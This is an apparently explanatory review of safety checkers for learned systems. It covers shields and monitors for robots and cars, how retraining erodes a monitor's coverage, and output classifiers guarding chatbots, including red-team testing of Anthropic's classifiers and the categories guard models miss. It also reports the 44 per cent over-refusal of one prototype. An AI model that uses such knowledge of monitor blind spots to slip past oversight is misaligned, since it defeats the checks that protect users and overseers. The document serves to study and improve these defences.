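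The guarantee is therefore most useful where people can list the dangers and measure the relevant quantities, as they can with a tank. The model can also omit everything irrelevant to safety, so a more complicated heater would not make the tank's shield harder to compute. According to Koenighofer and colleagues, the best current methods can handle billions of states, though real applications may need far more.

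### How small risks add up

Random failures also occur in machines and their surroundings. A shield that had to rule out every conceivable accident would often forbid every action, so designers set a limit, λ, on the risk of each action. For each state and action, a program calculates the probability of reaching an unsafe state within a fixed number of steps, assuming the system behaves as safely as possible after that action. The shield permits the action if this probability is at most λ.

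Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, proved a limit on the total risk over n steps of operation:

$$P(\text{unsafe within } n \text{ steps}) \le 1-(1-\lambda)^n$$

The bound holds for every policy that takes only permitted actions. It assumes the model's probabilities are correct and the shield always reads the state correctly. The system must also start in a state with at least one permitted action and never reach a safe state that has none. In outline, each step preserves safety with probability at least 1 − λ, so n steps preserve it with probability at least (1 − λ)ⁿ.

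With λ = 0.001 and 1,000 steps, the bound is

$$1-0.999^{1000}\approx 0.63$$

A limit of one in a thousand on the risk of each action allows a total risk of about 63 per cent over 1,000 steps. A controller that makes ten decisions a second takes that many steps in less than two minutes. To keep the total risk below 1 per cent, the designer would have to set λ, the per-action limit, to about one in 100,000.

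A simple example reaches this ceiling, though many systems will stay far below it. Suppose a robot can either wait, which carries no risk, or go, which causes an accident with probability λ. The shield assumes that the robot will wait after going, so it calculates the risk of "go" as exactly λ and permits it. The same thing happens at every later step. If the policy always chooses "go", the robot therefore avoids an accident for n steps with probability (1 − λ)ⁿ. Looking further ahead would not help, because the shield would still assume that the robot waits afterwards.

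A policy that always waits has no accidents behind the same shield. Both policies have the same guarantee, but their actual risks may be 63 per cent and zero. The policy still has a large effect on safety, even when the proof does not depend on it.

A shield could instead keep a running total of the risk the policy has taken and block further risky actions once the total reaches a limit. Koenighofer and colleagues object that such shields are hard to compute and tend to be too cautious, because they count a risky action toward the limit even after it has turned out well.

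The assumption that a permitted action is always available is also restrictive. Some earlier shields compared each action with the safest one available, so they always permitted at least one, but they gave no overall guarantee because even the safest action may be very dangerous. Scarbro and colleagues apply the same limit in every state, and in some states no action meets it. They call such a state *stuck*, and give an example in which a shielded controller is almost certain to reach one. In a stuck state, an aircraft on a taxiway can usually stop and wait for a person to take over, but a car in fast traffic may not be able to stop safely.

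### What happens when the shield has to read the state from a camera

Scarbro and colleagues then drop the assumption of perfect perception. Their test case is an aircraft that uses a camera to follow the centreline of a taxiway. The model divides the aircraft's position into five bands, from far left to far right of the centreline, and its heading into three, which makes 15 states. The aircraft can go straight, turn left or turn right. To allow for wind and faulty actuators, the model makes it deviate from the controller's command in one step out of ten. A neural network estimates the state from each image.

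Suppose the aircraft is at the far left of the taxiway, pointing straight ahead, but the network reports that it is at the far right. An ordinary shield looks up the permitted actions for the far right, where a left turn leads back towards the centre. From the aircraft's real position, a left turn takes it off the taxiway. The model and the rule are both correct, but the shield has applied them to the wrong state.

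A *conformal shield* works with a set of plausible states instead of a single estimate. The designer chooses a confidence level, such as 95 per cent, and a statistical method called conformal prediction uses labelled images kept back from training to make the sets large enough to contain the true state at least that often. The shield then permits an action only if it is safe enough in every state in the set. If the set contains both far left and far right, the shield forbids both turns, so the aircraft can only go straight. If going straight is too risky in either state, the shield permits no action at all.

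Scarbro and colleagues tested the method on a simulated wheeled robot instead of the aircraft. They collected 5,500 images, trained the network on 60 per cent of them and used 15 per cent, or 825 images, to calibrate the sets. They tried confidence levels of 95, 99 and 99.5 per cent and calculated the outcomes for runs of up to 30 steps. For comparison, they used an ordinary shield that relied on the network's single best estimate.

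The conformal shield generally made the robot less likely to leave the taxiway or turn too far, but it sometimes left the robot stuck, which the ordinary shield never did. At 95 per cent confidence, the robot rarely got stuck and completed more runs than it did with the ordinary shield. At higher confidence levels, the sets grew and more of them left no permitted action, so the robot completed fewer runs, and part of the added safety came from the robot being unable to move.

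The bound of 1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ assumes perfect perception, so it does not apply here. Scarbro and colleagues aimed for a weaker, single-step guarantee that, with the chosen confidence, a permitted action carries a risk of at most λ if perception is perfect from then on. They did not prove even this, because the policy affects the data on which the guarantee depends.

### How a policy can undermine a conformal guarantee

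The confidence level of a conformal set is an average over many images. It holds for new images only if they come from the same mix of situations as the calibration images, and a policy can change that mix by steering the aircraft to different places.

Suppose the sets contain the true state for 99.9 per cent of images taken near the centreline, but for only 80 per cent of those near the edges. If 5 per cent of the calibration images come from near the edges, the average is about 99 per cent. An engineer then installs a new policy that cuts corners to save time and spends half of each run near the edges. The average falls to about 90 per cent, although the camera, the network and the shield have not changed.

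A checker that never looks inside the policy can therefore still depend on it. After retraining the policy, an engineer would have to retest the calibration. The shield also changes the mix of situations the system encounters, because it blocks some routes the policy would have taken. Scarbro and colleagues note that the first calibration data would in practice come from an unshielded system acting at random. They suggest running the shielded system, collecting new images, recalibrating and repeating, but leave open whether this would establish the guarantee.

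### Measuring perception errors separately for each state

Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, avoid this problem by estimating the network's error rates separately for each state. A new policy may take the aircraft to the far left more often, but it should not change how often the network misreads images taken there.

These error rates are estimated from a limited number of images, so the method gives each rate a range. If the network misreads 2 out of 100 images from one state, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its true error rate runs from about 0.2 to 7 per cent. With 20 errors in 1,000 images, the interval narrows to between 1.2 and 3.1 per cent. To be confident about every state and every type of error at once, the designer needs somewhat wider ranges.

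During operation, the shield tracks the probability of each state, updating it after every action and every new output from the network. Because the error rates are ranges, these probabilities are ranges too. The shield permits an action only if the worst-case probability that it is acceptable is at least a threshold, β.

Scarbro and Mangal work through an example with two states. The probability of state 1 is currently between 0.4 and 0.6. The network then produces an output that has a probability of 0.7 to 0.9 in state 1 and 0.2 to 0.4 in state 2. In the worst case for state 1, its new probability is

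$$\frac{0.4\times 0.7}{0.4\times 0.7+0.6\times 0.4}\approx 0.54$$

and in the best case it is about 0.87. If an action is acceptable only in state 1, a shield with β = 0.5 permits it and one with β = 0.6 blocks it.

This method does have a proof that covers imperfect perception. If the true error rates lie within their ranges, any policy that keeps to the permitted actions stays safe for H steps with probability at least (βγ)ᴴ, where γ is the lowest probability that an acceptable action keeps the system in the safe region. This bound again weakens quickly with time. In the taxiing model γ is 1, so β = 0.95 guarantees only a 36 per cent chance of staying safe for 20 steps. In simulations at that setting, the aircraft avoided failure in 66 to 73 per cent of runs.

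Scarbro and Mangal also compared their shield with the conformal one, using the perception data from the 2025 study and a trained controller. Each run lasted up to 20 steps. The results below include a simpler version of their shield, which uses a single estimate of each error rate instead of a range:

| Shield | Setting | Failed | Stuck | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal | 99.5% confidence | 12.5% | 85.5% | 2% |
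| Conformal | 95% confidence | 75% | 0% | 25% |
| Interval-based | β = 0.90 | 32% | 46% | 22% |
| Single estimates | β = 0.95 | 47% | 15% | 38% |

None of these shields would be good enough for a real taxiway. In this model, an acceptable action never takes the aircraft out of the safe region, so a shield with correct state estimates would have prevented every failure in runs that started there. The conformal shield at 99.5 per cent had the fewest failures, but it left the aircraft stuck in most runs. At 95 per cent it never left the aircraft stuck, but three quarters of the runs failed. If each set had an independent 5 per cent chance of missing the true state, 64 per cent of 20-step runs would include at least one miss. The comparison assumed that the mix of situations stayed the same, so these results do not show what happens when a new policy upsets the calibration.

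The conformal shield struggles partly because it uses only the current image. An aircraft that was at the far left a moment ago cannot now be at the far right, and a shield that tracks probabilities over time can use this fact. In a separate test with error data from a real taxiing system, Scarbro and Mangal compared two shields that used single estimates of the error rates. At the settings that completed the most runs, the shield that considered only the current output failed in 64 per cent of runs, and the one that also used the history failed in 36 per cent. Uber's software in Tempe discarded similar information when it erased the pedestrian's earlier positions.

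The interval-based shield still failed in about a quarter of runs with the real error data. Scarbro and Mangal attribute much of this to the task, because an image often fits several positions and no shield can recover information the sensor did not supply. Their other simulations support this. In a pole-balancing task, where the network's output almost identifies the state, every shield they tested failed in at most 3 per cent of runs and none got stuck. In a navigation task with 50 states but only three possible observations, the interval-based shield cut failures to about 6 per cent but got stuck in about 80 per cent of runs.

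A third task comes close to removing the concepts that define the danger. A robot must cross a grid without hitting an obstacle or running out of fuel, but Scarbro and Mangal hid from the robot whether it had crashed and whether it had fuel left. A strict shield based on single estimates prevented every failure but got stuck in 84 per cent of runs. A lenient shield that considered only the current observation completed 97 per cent of runs and failed in 3 per cent. The strict shield must therefore have stopped many runs that would have ended safely. The full interval-based method was too slow for this task, which has 344 states, and even for the pole-balancing task, which has 82.

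Separate error rates protect against a change of policy only if the states capture everything that affects perception. Each state on the taxiway covers a range of positions and does not include speed. A policy that moves faster might produce blurrier images in the same state, which the network would misread more often. Fog could also push the error rates outside their ranges under any policy.

### Correcting the input instead of blocking the action

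*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) tests a different remedy on a simulated car in rain and fog. The car has to stay in its lane and keep a safe distance from the car in front. One neural network detects the car in front and another detects the lane. The control software is conventional and uses the RSS formula for emergency braking. The 54 scenarios combine three types of road, six weather conditions and three steering controllers.

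The car was safe in all 54 scenarios when it had perfect information from the simulator. When it used the neural networks instead, it was safe in only the nine clear-weather scenarios, and in the other 45 it left its lane or hit the car in front. The controllers were the same in both tests, so these failures came from perception. Because Miao and colleagues chose five kinds of extreme weather, the result does not show how often such a car would fail in ordinary driving.

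Miao and colleagues' correction resembles a conformal shield, but it changes the controller's input instead of blocking its output. They recorded about 5,000 pairs of true states and perception outputs over three hours of simulated driving in 20 weather conditions. They used these pairs to train another network, which takes a perception output and produces a set of states that could have caused it. The controller then acts as if the riskiest state in the set were the true one. If the estimated gap to the car in front is 30 metres but 20 metres is also plausible, the controller plans for 20. The controller always has a state to act on, so the car cannot get stuck the way a shielded system can.

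Miao and colleagues prove that the corrected system stays safe under two main assumptions. The set must always contain the true state, and any action that is safe in a riskier state must also be safe in a less risky one. The second assumption suits braking better than steering. Braking early for another car is usually harmless if that car is further away than expected, but steering right because the controlled car might be at the left edge of its lane is dangerous if it is actually at the right edge.

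With the correction, the car was safe in 33 of the 45 scenarios it had previously failed (73 per cent) and remained safe in the nine it had already passed. It took 2.8 per cent longer to finish on average than with perfect perception, so it did not stay safe by crawling or stopping. In the logs of the 12 scenarios it still failed, the true state had at some point fallen outside the set, which violated the first assumption, so the proof no longer applied. In separate test data, the set contained the true state 91.2 per cent of the time.

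The results also differed between the three steering controllers, although each faced the same 15 bad-weather scenarios with the same perception networks and correction. The car was safe in all 15 with a simple geometric controller, in 12 with a method called Stanley and in six with one called Pure Pursuit. With perfect perception, the car had been safe in every scenario with all three controllers.

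A likely explanation is that the controllers steered the car into different positions, and the correction network was trained on too few examples of some of them. Miao and colleagues collected the training data with a single safe controller, but they did not test this explanation. If it is right, an engineer who replaced the steering controller would have to collect new data and retest the correction network, even though the network's code had not changed.

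## Can a better policy make its checker less effective?

A checker's coverage depends on which dangerous failures the policy has, and retraining changes those failures. If retraining mostly removes failures that the checker would have caught, coverage falls even though the checker is unchanged. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, found this effect in a simulated car. In some comparisons, the effect was so strong that the car crashed more often with the better driving network.

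### Five versions of one driving network

Terrosi and colleagues used CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. A single neural network, trained by reinforcement learning, turned sensor data into driving commands. They saved it at five stages of training, giving five versions of one policy. The checker, which they call a safety monitor, was the same for all five. It was a conventional program that used lidar, a sensor the network did not have. It estimated how fast the car was approaching an object ahead from two successive scans, and braked if the car was about to get too close to stop in time.

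Each version drove the same 2,400 trips. The trips started from 150 places in a simulated town, with four traffic settings and four random variations of each. The default setting had 30 pedestrians and 15 other vehicles, and the other three doubled the pedestrians, the vehicles or both.

The network first drove each trip without the monitor until it crashed or arrived. Terrosi and colleagues then replayed the recorded trip with the monitor running, but let the monitor brake only in the last two seconds before the crash. If they had simply driven the trip again, an early false alarm could have slowed the car so that it never met the same danger. The replay shows what the monitor would have done about each crash, which can't be learned from the public accident records of Cruise and Waymo.

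The second and fifth versions were the two best drivers. The table shows how the results changed from the second to the fifth:

| Traffic | Crashes per km without monitor | Coverage | Crashes per km with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.50 → 0.29 | 0.76 → 0.57 | 0.120 → 0.125 |
| Twice the pedestrians | 0.48 → 0.32 | 0.73 → 0.54 | 0.130 → 0.147 |
| Twice the vehicles | 0.69 → 0.51 | 0.75 → 0.60 | 0.173 → 0.204 |
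| Twice both | 0.74 → 0.55 | 0.74 → 0.60 | 0.192 → 0.220 |

In every setting, the fifth version crashed less than the second when neither had the monitor, but more when both did. With twice the vehicles, the fifth version had 26 per cent fewer crashes than the second without the monitor and 18 per cent more with it. Every version was still safer with the monitor than without it.

The fall in coverage is better established than the rise in crashes. Each figure comes from 600 trips with at most one crash per trip, and Terrosi and colleagues give no margins of error. The fall in coverage from 0.76 to 0.57 is almost certainly too large to be chance. The 4 per cent rise in crashes in default traffic could easily be chance, and even the 18 per cent rise might be, although crashes rose in all four settings.

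More training did not always reduce coverage. Between the first and second versions, the network's own crash rate in default traffic fell from 0.95 to 0.50 per km while coverage stayed at 0.76, so the crash rate with the monitor also nearly halved. The third version drove worse than the second, and the monitor also caught a smaller share of its crashes.

### Why coverage falls, and when the car becomes less safe

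Multiplying the crash rate by the coverage gives the rate of crashes the monitor prevented. In default traffic, this was 0.38 per km for the second version of the network and 0.17 for the fifth. The rate of crashes the monitor missed stayed at about 0.12 per km. The network's improvement therefore came entirely from crashes that the monitor would have prevented.

An invented example with two types of danger shows how this can happen. Suppose a monitor prevents 90 per cent of crashes into cars ahead but only 10 per cent of side-on crashes, where braking seldom helps. Before retraining, the policy would cause 80 crashes of the first type and 20 of the second per 100,000 km. The table compares three possible results of retraining:

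| Policy | Cars ahead | Side-on | Coverage | Crashes with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 80 | 20 | 74% | 26 |
| Fewer crashes into cars ahead | 20 | 20 | 50% | 20 |
| The same, but more side-on crashes | 20 | 30 | 42% | 29 |
| No crashes into cars ahead | 0 | 20 | 10% | 18 |

In the second row, the policy has improved by 60 per cent, but the car with its monitor has improved by only 23 per cent. In the third, the policy causes half as many crashes as before, yet the car with its monitor is less safe. Each new side-on danger adds 0.9 crashes, while each danger from a car ahead that training removes prevents only 0.1, so one new side-on danger cancels the benefit of removing nine dangers from cars ahead.

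In the last row, coverage is lowest but the car is safest, so low coverage doesn't prove that retraining has done harm. If the monitor still catches the same share of each type of danger, the car can become less safe only if the policy creates more dangers of some type, for example by learning to cross junctions faster.

The same condition can be written without types. If f is the policy's own crash rate and c is the coverage, the crash rate with the monitor is

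$$f\,(1-c)$$

The product f(1 − c) rises when the miss rate, 1 − c, grows by a larger factor than f shrinks. In Terrosi and colleagues' default traffic, f shrank by a factor of 1.72, while the miss rate grew by a factor of 1.79, from 0.24 to 0.43.

Coverage also depends on the policy in systems without neural networks. Terrosi and colleagues take this point from Popov and Strigini's *Assessing Asymmetric Fault-Tolerant Software* (2010), which is about systems where one part does the computation and another detects its errors. The problem is more pressing with machine learning because companies retrain their networks often.

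Some training methods target the dangers a checker can detect. *Runtime-Safety-Guided Policy Repair* (2020) describes a method that turns a safety controller's interventions into new training data for the policy. Terrosi and colleagues leave open whether training a policy on a monitor's alerts would further reduce the monitor's coverage. The arithmetic suggests it would, because the policy would learn most about the dangers the monitor already handles. The car could still become safer, as in the last row of the example.

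### What the experiment leaves open

Terrosi and colleagues present their result as proof that the effect exists, but do not estimate how common it is. Their car was far from ready for the road, since even the fifth version crashed about once every 3.4 km in default traffic without the monitor and once every 8 km with it. All five versions came from a single training run, and another run might have removed different failures. There appears to be no direct replication, so it is unknown whether the effect is larger or smaller in a mature car.

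In the replay, the monitor also could not cause crashes. Across the experiment, it raised false alerts in 0.4 to 1 per cent of time steps. At the simulator's ten steps a second, that averages one every 10 to 25 seconds, although alerts may come in bursts. On a real road, needless braking could cause a rear-end collision. Terrosi and colleagues point out that a better policy could increase this risk by learning bold manoeuvres that are safe unless the monitor brakes partway through.

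The paper does not examine the network's internal concepts or include a breakdown of the missed crashes by type. The monitor could have missed some dangers because it lacked a concept, but it might also have detected the obstacle and braked too late. The experiment therefore shows that the mix of failures matters, but not that concept mismatch caused the change.

### Policies trained with a shield and run without it

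Training can also leave a policy with more of the failures that its checker catches. If the checker blocks dangerous actions during training, the policy may never learn to avoid them itself. The checker then looks very effective, partly because the policy depends on it. Several experiments have measured this dependence by removing the checker after training.

Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, 2022) trained agents to play a two-player version of the computer game Snake. A player wins by eating all its own apples first or by making the other snake crash. The shield blocked moves that were too likely to cause a collision. Each trained agent played 1,000 games with the shield and 1,000 without it. An agent trained without the shield won 913 games with it and 870 without it. An agent trained with the shield won 906 games with it and 698 without it.

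The same shield therefore added 43 wins for one agent and 208 for the other. An engineer who tested the shield only on the second agent would greatly overestimate how much it helps the first.

In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) found a larger effect when a simulated robot had to cross a room full of obstacles. Their checker was a *safety filter*, which changes an unsafe command as little as necessary to make it safe. A policy trained with the filter reached its goal in 98.8 per cent of 1,000 test rooms with the filter on, but in only 38.7 per cent with it off. A policy trained and tested without the filter succeeded in 51.4 per cent.

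Penalising a policy for needing correction can largely remove this dependence. When Yang and colleagues trained a policy with the filter and also penalised unsafe proposals and large corrections, it succeeded in 92.7 per cent of rooms when run without the filter. The penalty accounted for most of this result, since a policy trained with the penalty and no filter reached 91.9 per cent. They also trained a humanoid robot with both methods, and it avoided obstacles and climbed stairs without a filter.

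In Snake, a penalty for each blocked move helped much less. The better of two penalised agents won 776 games without the shield, fewer than the 870 won by the agent trained without one. Könighofer and colleagues suggest that the agent learned more from a collision than from a penalty for a move that might later lead to one.

The strength of the penalty for corrections also matters. In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) trained a simulated drone to fly a figure of eight, with a maximum score of 250 for following the path. When trained under a weak penalty, the drone scored 212.6 with its filter and 11.2 without it. When the penalty was 100 times as strong, it scored 210.7 in both cases.

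The equal scores measured how closely the drone followed the path, not whether it was safe without the filter. Every policy that Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues tested broke the safety limits at least sometimes when they removed the filter. A policy can therefore learn to do its task without the checker and still need it for safety.

A study of six grid-based tasks gives a partly contrary result. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022), the agents could observe only part of their surroundings and seldom received a reward. Carr and colleagues trained some agents with a shield for the first 1,000 of 5,000 episodes, then switched it off and let them continue learning. The table gives the average number of safety violations they counted after learning:

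| Training | Violations after learning |
|---|---|
| No shield | 1,023 |
| Shield switched off suddenly | 502 |
| Shield switched off gradually | 5 |
| Shield kept on | 0 |

Early shielding helped here, probably for two reasons. An agent without a shield often failed before it found any reward, so it learned little about the task. The agents that lost their shield also kept learning, so they could discover which actions it had been blocking, and the gradual switch-off exposed them to those dangers a few at a time. In the Snake and navigation experiments, by contrast, the policies did not learn after losing their checkers.

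A policy can depend on its checker without losing performance if the checker will stay in place. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a policy trained and deployed with the same valid filter can eventually perform as well as one trained with the safety constraints in mind. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) calls it "critical" to use the same filter in training and deployment, because the policy learns to avoid triggering unnecessary corrections from that filter. An engineer who replaces the filter should therefore retest the policy, even if the new filter is better.

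### When a safety case uses an old miss rate

A safety case is a documented argument that a system is safe enough to use. For a self-driving car whose policy has a checker, a tempting way to estimate the crash rate is to multiply the policy's rate of dangerous failures by the checker's miss rate. By this estimate, if the policy fails dangerously once every 100,000 km and the checker misses one failure in 1,000, the car should crash once every 100 million km.

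Testing the policy and the checker separately takes far less driving than testing them together. To show directly, with 95 per cent confidence, a rate of at most one crash per 100 million km, a company would need about 300 million km without a crash. Separate tests would take roughly 300,000 km without a dangerous failure by the policy and 3,000 simulated dangers without a miss by the checker.

Multiplying the failure rate by the miss rate is correct if both describe the same policy under the same conditions. The mistake is to update the failure rate after retraining and keep the old miss rate. Terrosi and colleagues calculated the effect of this in their experiment, using the fifth version's failure rate and the second version's miss rate. Averaged over the four kinds of traffic, the predicted crash rate was 0.107 per km, 39 per cent below the actual 0.174. The calculation also predicted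 a 31 per cent improvement over the second version, when the crash rate had risen by 13 per cent.

The better the checker, the smaller the drop in coverage that can cancel out an improvement in the policy. Suppose retraining halves the policy's failure rate but the checker's coverage falls from 99.9 to 99.7 per cent. The miss rate has tripled, so the car crashes 50 per cent more often than before. Using the old miss rate, the company would predict half as many crashes as before. To notice the change, it would have to test the checker on thousands of the new policy's failures, which become harder to collect as the policy improves.

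Terrosi and colleagues conclude that engineers must reassess the policy and the monitor together after every change to the policy. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) extends this requirement to changes in the monitor or the backup controller, and lists what to retest: detection errors, response delays and whether the robot can still recover. Sometimes engineers can also update the checker, as in one system in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026), where they retrain the policy together with the learned function that marks the boundary of its safe region.

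Some of the old test results may still be useful if engineers record coverage separately for each type of danger, much as Scarbro and Mangal measure perception errors separately for each state. Engineers can then combine those figures with the new policy's mix of failures. This gives the right answer in every row of the two-type example. The method fails if retraining produces a type of danger that nobody has listed, or makes a familiar one harder to stop, for instance because the car drives faster.

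Another approach avoids relying on an average. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) considers a second channel so simple and thoroughly analysed that engineers can plausibly claim it is perfect. A perfect checker catches every danger whatever the policy does, and a shield with a correct model and correct inputs offers a similar guarantee. Engineers are unlikely to be able to claim perfection for a monitor that has to recognise pedestrians in traffic.

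Operators can't measure a monitor's coverage by counting its interventions. *Who Improves the Robot?* warns that raising alarm thresholds just to reduce interventions can hide declining safety. Retraining can have the same effect even if the thresholds stay the same. In the default traffic conditions that Terrosi and colleagues tested, the monitor prevented less than half as many crashes per kilometre with the fifth version as with the second. An operator who saw only that number might conclude that the car had become much safer, although its crash rate had not fallen.

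## What do classifiers and written rules miss when they guard language models?

Chatbots also have safety checkers, but these check text instead of distances and speeds. The usual checker is an *output classifier*, a model trained to detect when a language model's text breaks a written policy (a document that lists what is forbidden, as opposed to a learned policy). The classifier is learned, but it uses categories that people wrote down. The written policy may have no category for a harmful case, or the classifier may apply a category more broadly or narrowly than its writers intended.

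### From a written policy to a threshold

Meta released Llama Guard in 2023. *Bielik Guard* (2026) credits it with pioneering the use of language models as safety classifiers, guided by a list of hazards that developers could adapt. Llama Guard 3 has 14 hazard categories, including violent crimes, hate, defamation and elections.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic builds a classifier from a document it calls a constitution, which lists permitted and forbidden content. The constitution for chemical weapons forbids help with acquiring restricted chemicals and permits explanations of high-school chemistry. A language model without safety training writes questions for each category, along with harmful and harmless answers. Translation and paraphrasing make these examples more varied. The researchers then add ordinary harmless conversations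 and train a language model to tell harmful content from harmless content.

The finished classifier reads an answer as the chatbot writes it. After each token (a word or part of a word), it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and the system stops the answer if the estimate passes a threshold. A lower threshold catches more harmful answers but also stops more harmless ones. Sharma and colleagues chose the thresholds that caught the most attacks while keeping false alarms within set limits. In one collection of longer chats, they let the classifiers raise the share of harmless requests refused by at most 0.5 percentage points.

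A classifier's boundary between safe and unsafe text depends on its training data as well as the written policy. Alibaba's Qwen team trained its classifiers on 1.19 million examples. According to its *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), when the team doubled the proportion of safe examples, the classifier began to accept borderline texts that it had previously classified as unsafe, although the rules had not changed. The team used this effect to train a strict version and a lenient one, and labelled a text "controversial" if the two disagreed about it.

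A classifier can also learn an unintended concept. The Qwen team paired "How to make a bomb" with "How to make a cake" so that the classifier would not treat the word "make" as a sign of danger.

### What Anthropic's classifiers block, and at what cost

Anthropic's first prototype was hard to defeat. An estimated 183 active testers spent more than 3,000 hours attacking it, for rewards of up to $15,000. None found a single strategy that got the model to answer all ten test questions in even half the detail an unprotected model would give. However, the prototype refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which made it impractical to use.

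An improved version, which covered only chemical weapons, refused far less often. Sharma and colleagues tested it on attacks that used techniques absent from its training data. The guarded chatbot refused more than 95 per cent of them, compared with 14 per cent without the classifiers. In a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 extra refusals. The classifiers also added 23.7 per cent to the cost of running the chatbot.

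We can estimate coverage from these figures because the same chatbot faced the attacks with and without its classifiers. Attacks succeeded 86 per cent of the time without the classifiers and less than 5 per cent with them, so the classifiers prevented at least 94 per cent of the failures. Like the figure for the driving network that Terrosi and colleagues retrained, this one applies only to one model and one mix of dangers. The mix also changes more than it does on a road, because attackers look for whatever the classifiers miss.

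### Judging the reply together with the prompt

The 2025 system used one classifier for the user's prompt and another for the chatbot's reply, and the second did not receive the prompt. Some replies are hard to judge without the prompt. For example, "Yes, and double the amount for a larger one" is harmless if the user asked about cakes but dangerous if they asked about explosives.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, therefore built an *exchange classifier*, which judges the reply in the context of the whole conversation. They compared it with their own version of the older design, then developed two systems that also judge prompt and reply together but use less compute. In the table, an attack counts as a serious weakness if it got more than five of eight test questions answered in at least half the detail an unprotected model gives. Compute use is relative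 to the older design.

| System | Serious weaknesses found | Testers' queries | Ordinary traffic refused | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two exchange classifiers in sequence | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Final system | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

With the exchange classifier, the rate of serious weaknesses fell by about half, from 0.019 to 0.009 per thousand queries, and so did refusals of ordinary traffic. Moving a threshold could not have done this, because it lowers one rate by raising the other. Both rates probably fell because the classifier could use the prompt to tell whether an ambiguous reply was harmful or harmless.

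Context may not explain all of the improvement, because the exchange classifier used a larger model to read replies than the older design did. The counts are also small enough that, if both systems were equally vulnerable, a result at least this favourable to the new one would occur about one time in four. But the two later systems had similarly low rates, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

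The exchange classifier cost 50 per cent more to run than the older design. To reduce this cost, Cunningham and colleagues had a cheap classifier screen all traffic and pass about 10 per cent of it to a stronger one. In the final system, a probe on the chatbot's own activations first screens the traffic at almost no cost and passes on about 5.5 per cent. If the older design costs about as much as the 2025 system did, the final system adds less than 1 per cent to the cost of running the chatbot. The final system's refusal rate comes from a trial on live traffic in December 2025.

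### What the conversation leaves open

Even a complete conversation may not reveal who is asking or why. Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, note that information suitable for a trained intelligence officer may be unsuitable for a schoolchild. If both type the same words, the classifier receives the same input and must treat them alike. This sets a minimum error rate, as it does for a car's checker that cannot tell a burning vehicle from a parked one. An operator could lower that rate by verifying who its users are, but the users would lose some privacy.

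Other categories depend on facts about the world. *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says* (Egal and Taskin, 2026) lists the definitions that Llama Guard and other systems use. Llama Guard's defamation category covers claims that are "verifiably false" and likely to injure a living person's reputation. Its elections category covers factually incorrect information about electoral systems. "The polls close at eight" may be correct in one state and wrong in another, and a change in the law can turn a correct answer into misinformation. A classifier that cannot look up the facts can rely only on what it retained from training.

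A harmful situation may also fall outside every category. Egal and Taskin give the example of a child who asks for help with her volcano homework. She mentions in passing that her arm is sore and that her mother's boyfriend loses his temper when she gets something wrong. An output classifier would let an answer about volcanoes through because the answer is harmless. Many written policies mention child abuse, but only to forbid the chatbot from encouraging or depicting it, or the user from seeking it.

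Egal and Taskin examined 174 categories from 17 published safety policies and test sets. Of the 144 with clear enough definitions, 104 concern what the model writes, 25 concern what the user intends, and 15 concern the user's own situation or the effect on the user. None covers a user who reports being harmed by another person. Companies may have unpublished categories that cover this case, so the audit does not prove that every classifier in use lacks the concept.

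In August 2026, two researchers sent five invented messages to six public chatbots. None of the 30 replies included the open follow-up question that specialists in interviewing children recommend. In one message, a child described the abuse of a friend and asked how to keep it secret. All six chatbots recognised the harm and refused. They did much worse when a child mentioned her own injury in passing. The test was small, and the researchers scored the replies themselves, initially disagreeing on six of the 30. They also tested whole chatbots, so the results cannot distinguish a classifier's failure from the underlying model's.

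Adding a category would not solve the problem. Suppose one in 1,000 complaints about home life reveals abuse, and a classifier catches 90 per cent of these while wrongly flagging 5 per cent of the rest. Among 100,000 complaints, it would find 90 of the 100 real cases and raise 4,995 false alarms. It would also need a suitable response to the complaints it flags. Classifiers usually block text, which would leave the child without an answer, and a message to a parent might reach the abuser. Conversations have no default as safe as slowing down, which a car can often do when its checker is unsure.

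### How far do guard models disagree?

Classifiers from different organisations often classify the same text differently. Indira Saravanan and Fraser compared three of them: Llama Guard 3, Google's ShieldGemma, and WildGuard from the Allen Institute for AI. Five open language models answered 346 harmful questions under four conditions, and each classifier judged all the answers. The table gives the percentage of answers that each classifier labelled unsafe. The figures are low partly because the language models often refused to answer.

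| Subject of the question | Llama Guard 3 | ShieldGemma | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud and scams | 14.8 | 0.2 | 16.2 |
| Financial crimes | 17.2 | 0.8 | 23.0 |
| Cyberattacks | 24.0 | 4.2 | 22.2 |
| Chemical weapons | 15.8 | 33.0 | 19.0 |
| Assault | 8.2 | 26.0 | 23.0 |
| All subjects | 14.1 | 16.9 | 19.6 |

The overall rates are fairly close, but they differ widely by subject. ShieldGemma's four categories are dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexually explicit material. Fraud is a missing concept, since no category names it and ShieldGemma flagged almost no answers about it.

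Both ShieldGemma and Llama Guard have a category that should cover chemical weapons, but ShieldGemma flagged twice as many answers on the topic as Llama Guard did. The two classifiers may draw the category's boundary in different places, or one of them may have misclassified many answers. The study has no human labels to show which classifier was right.

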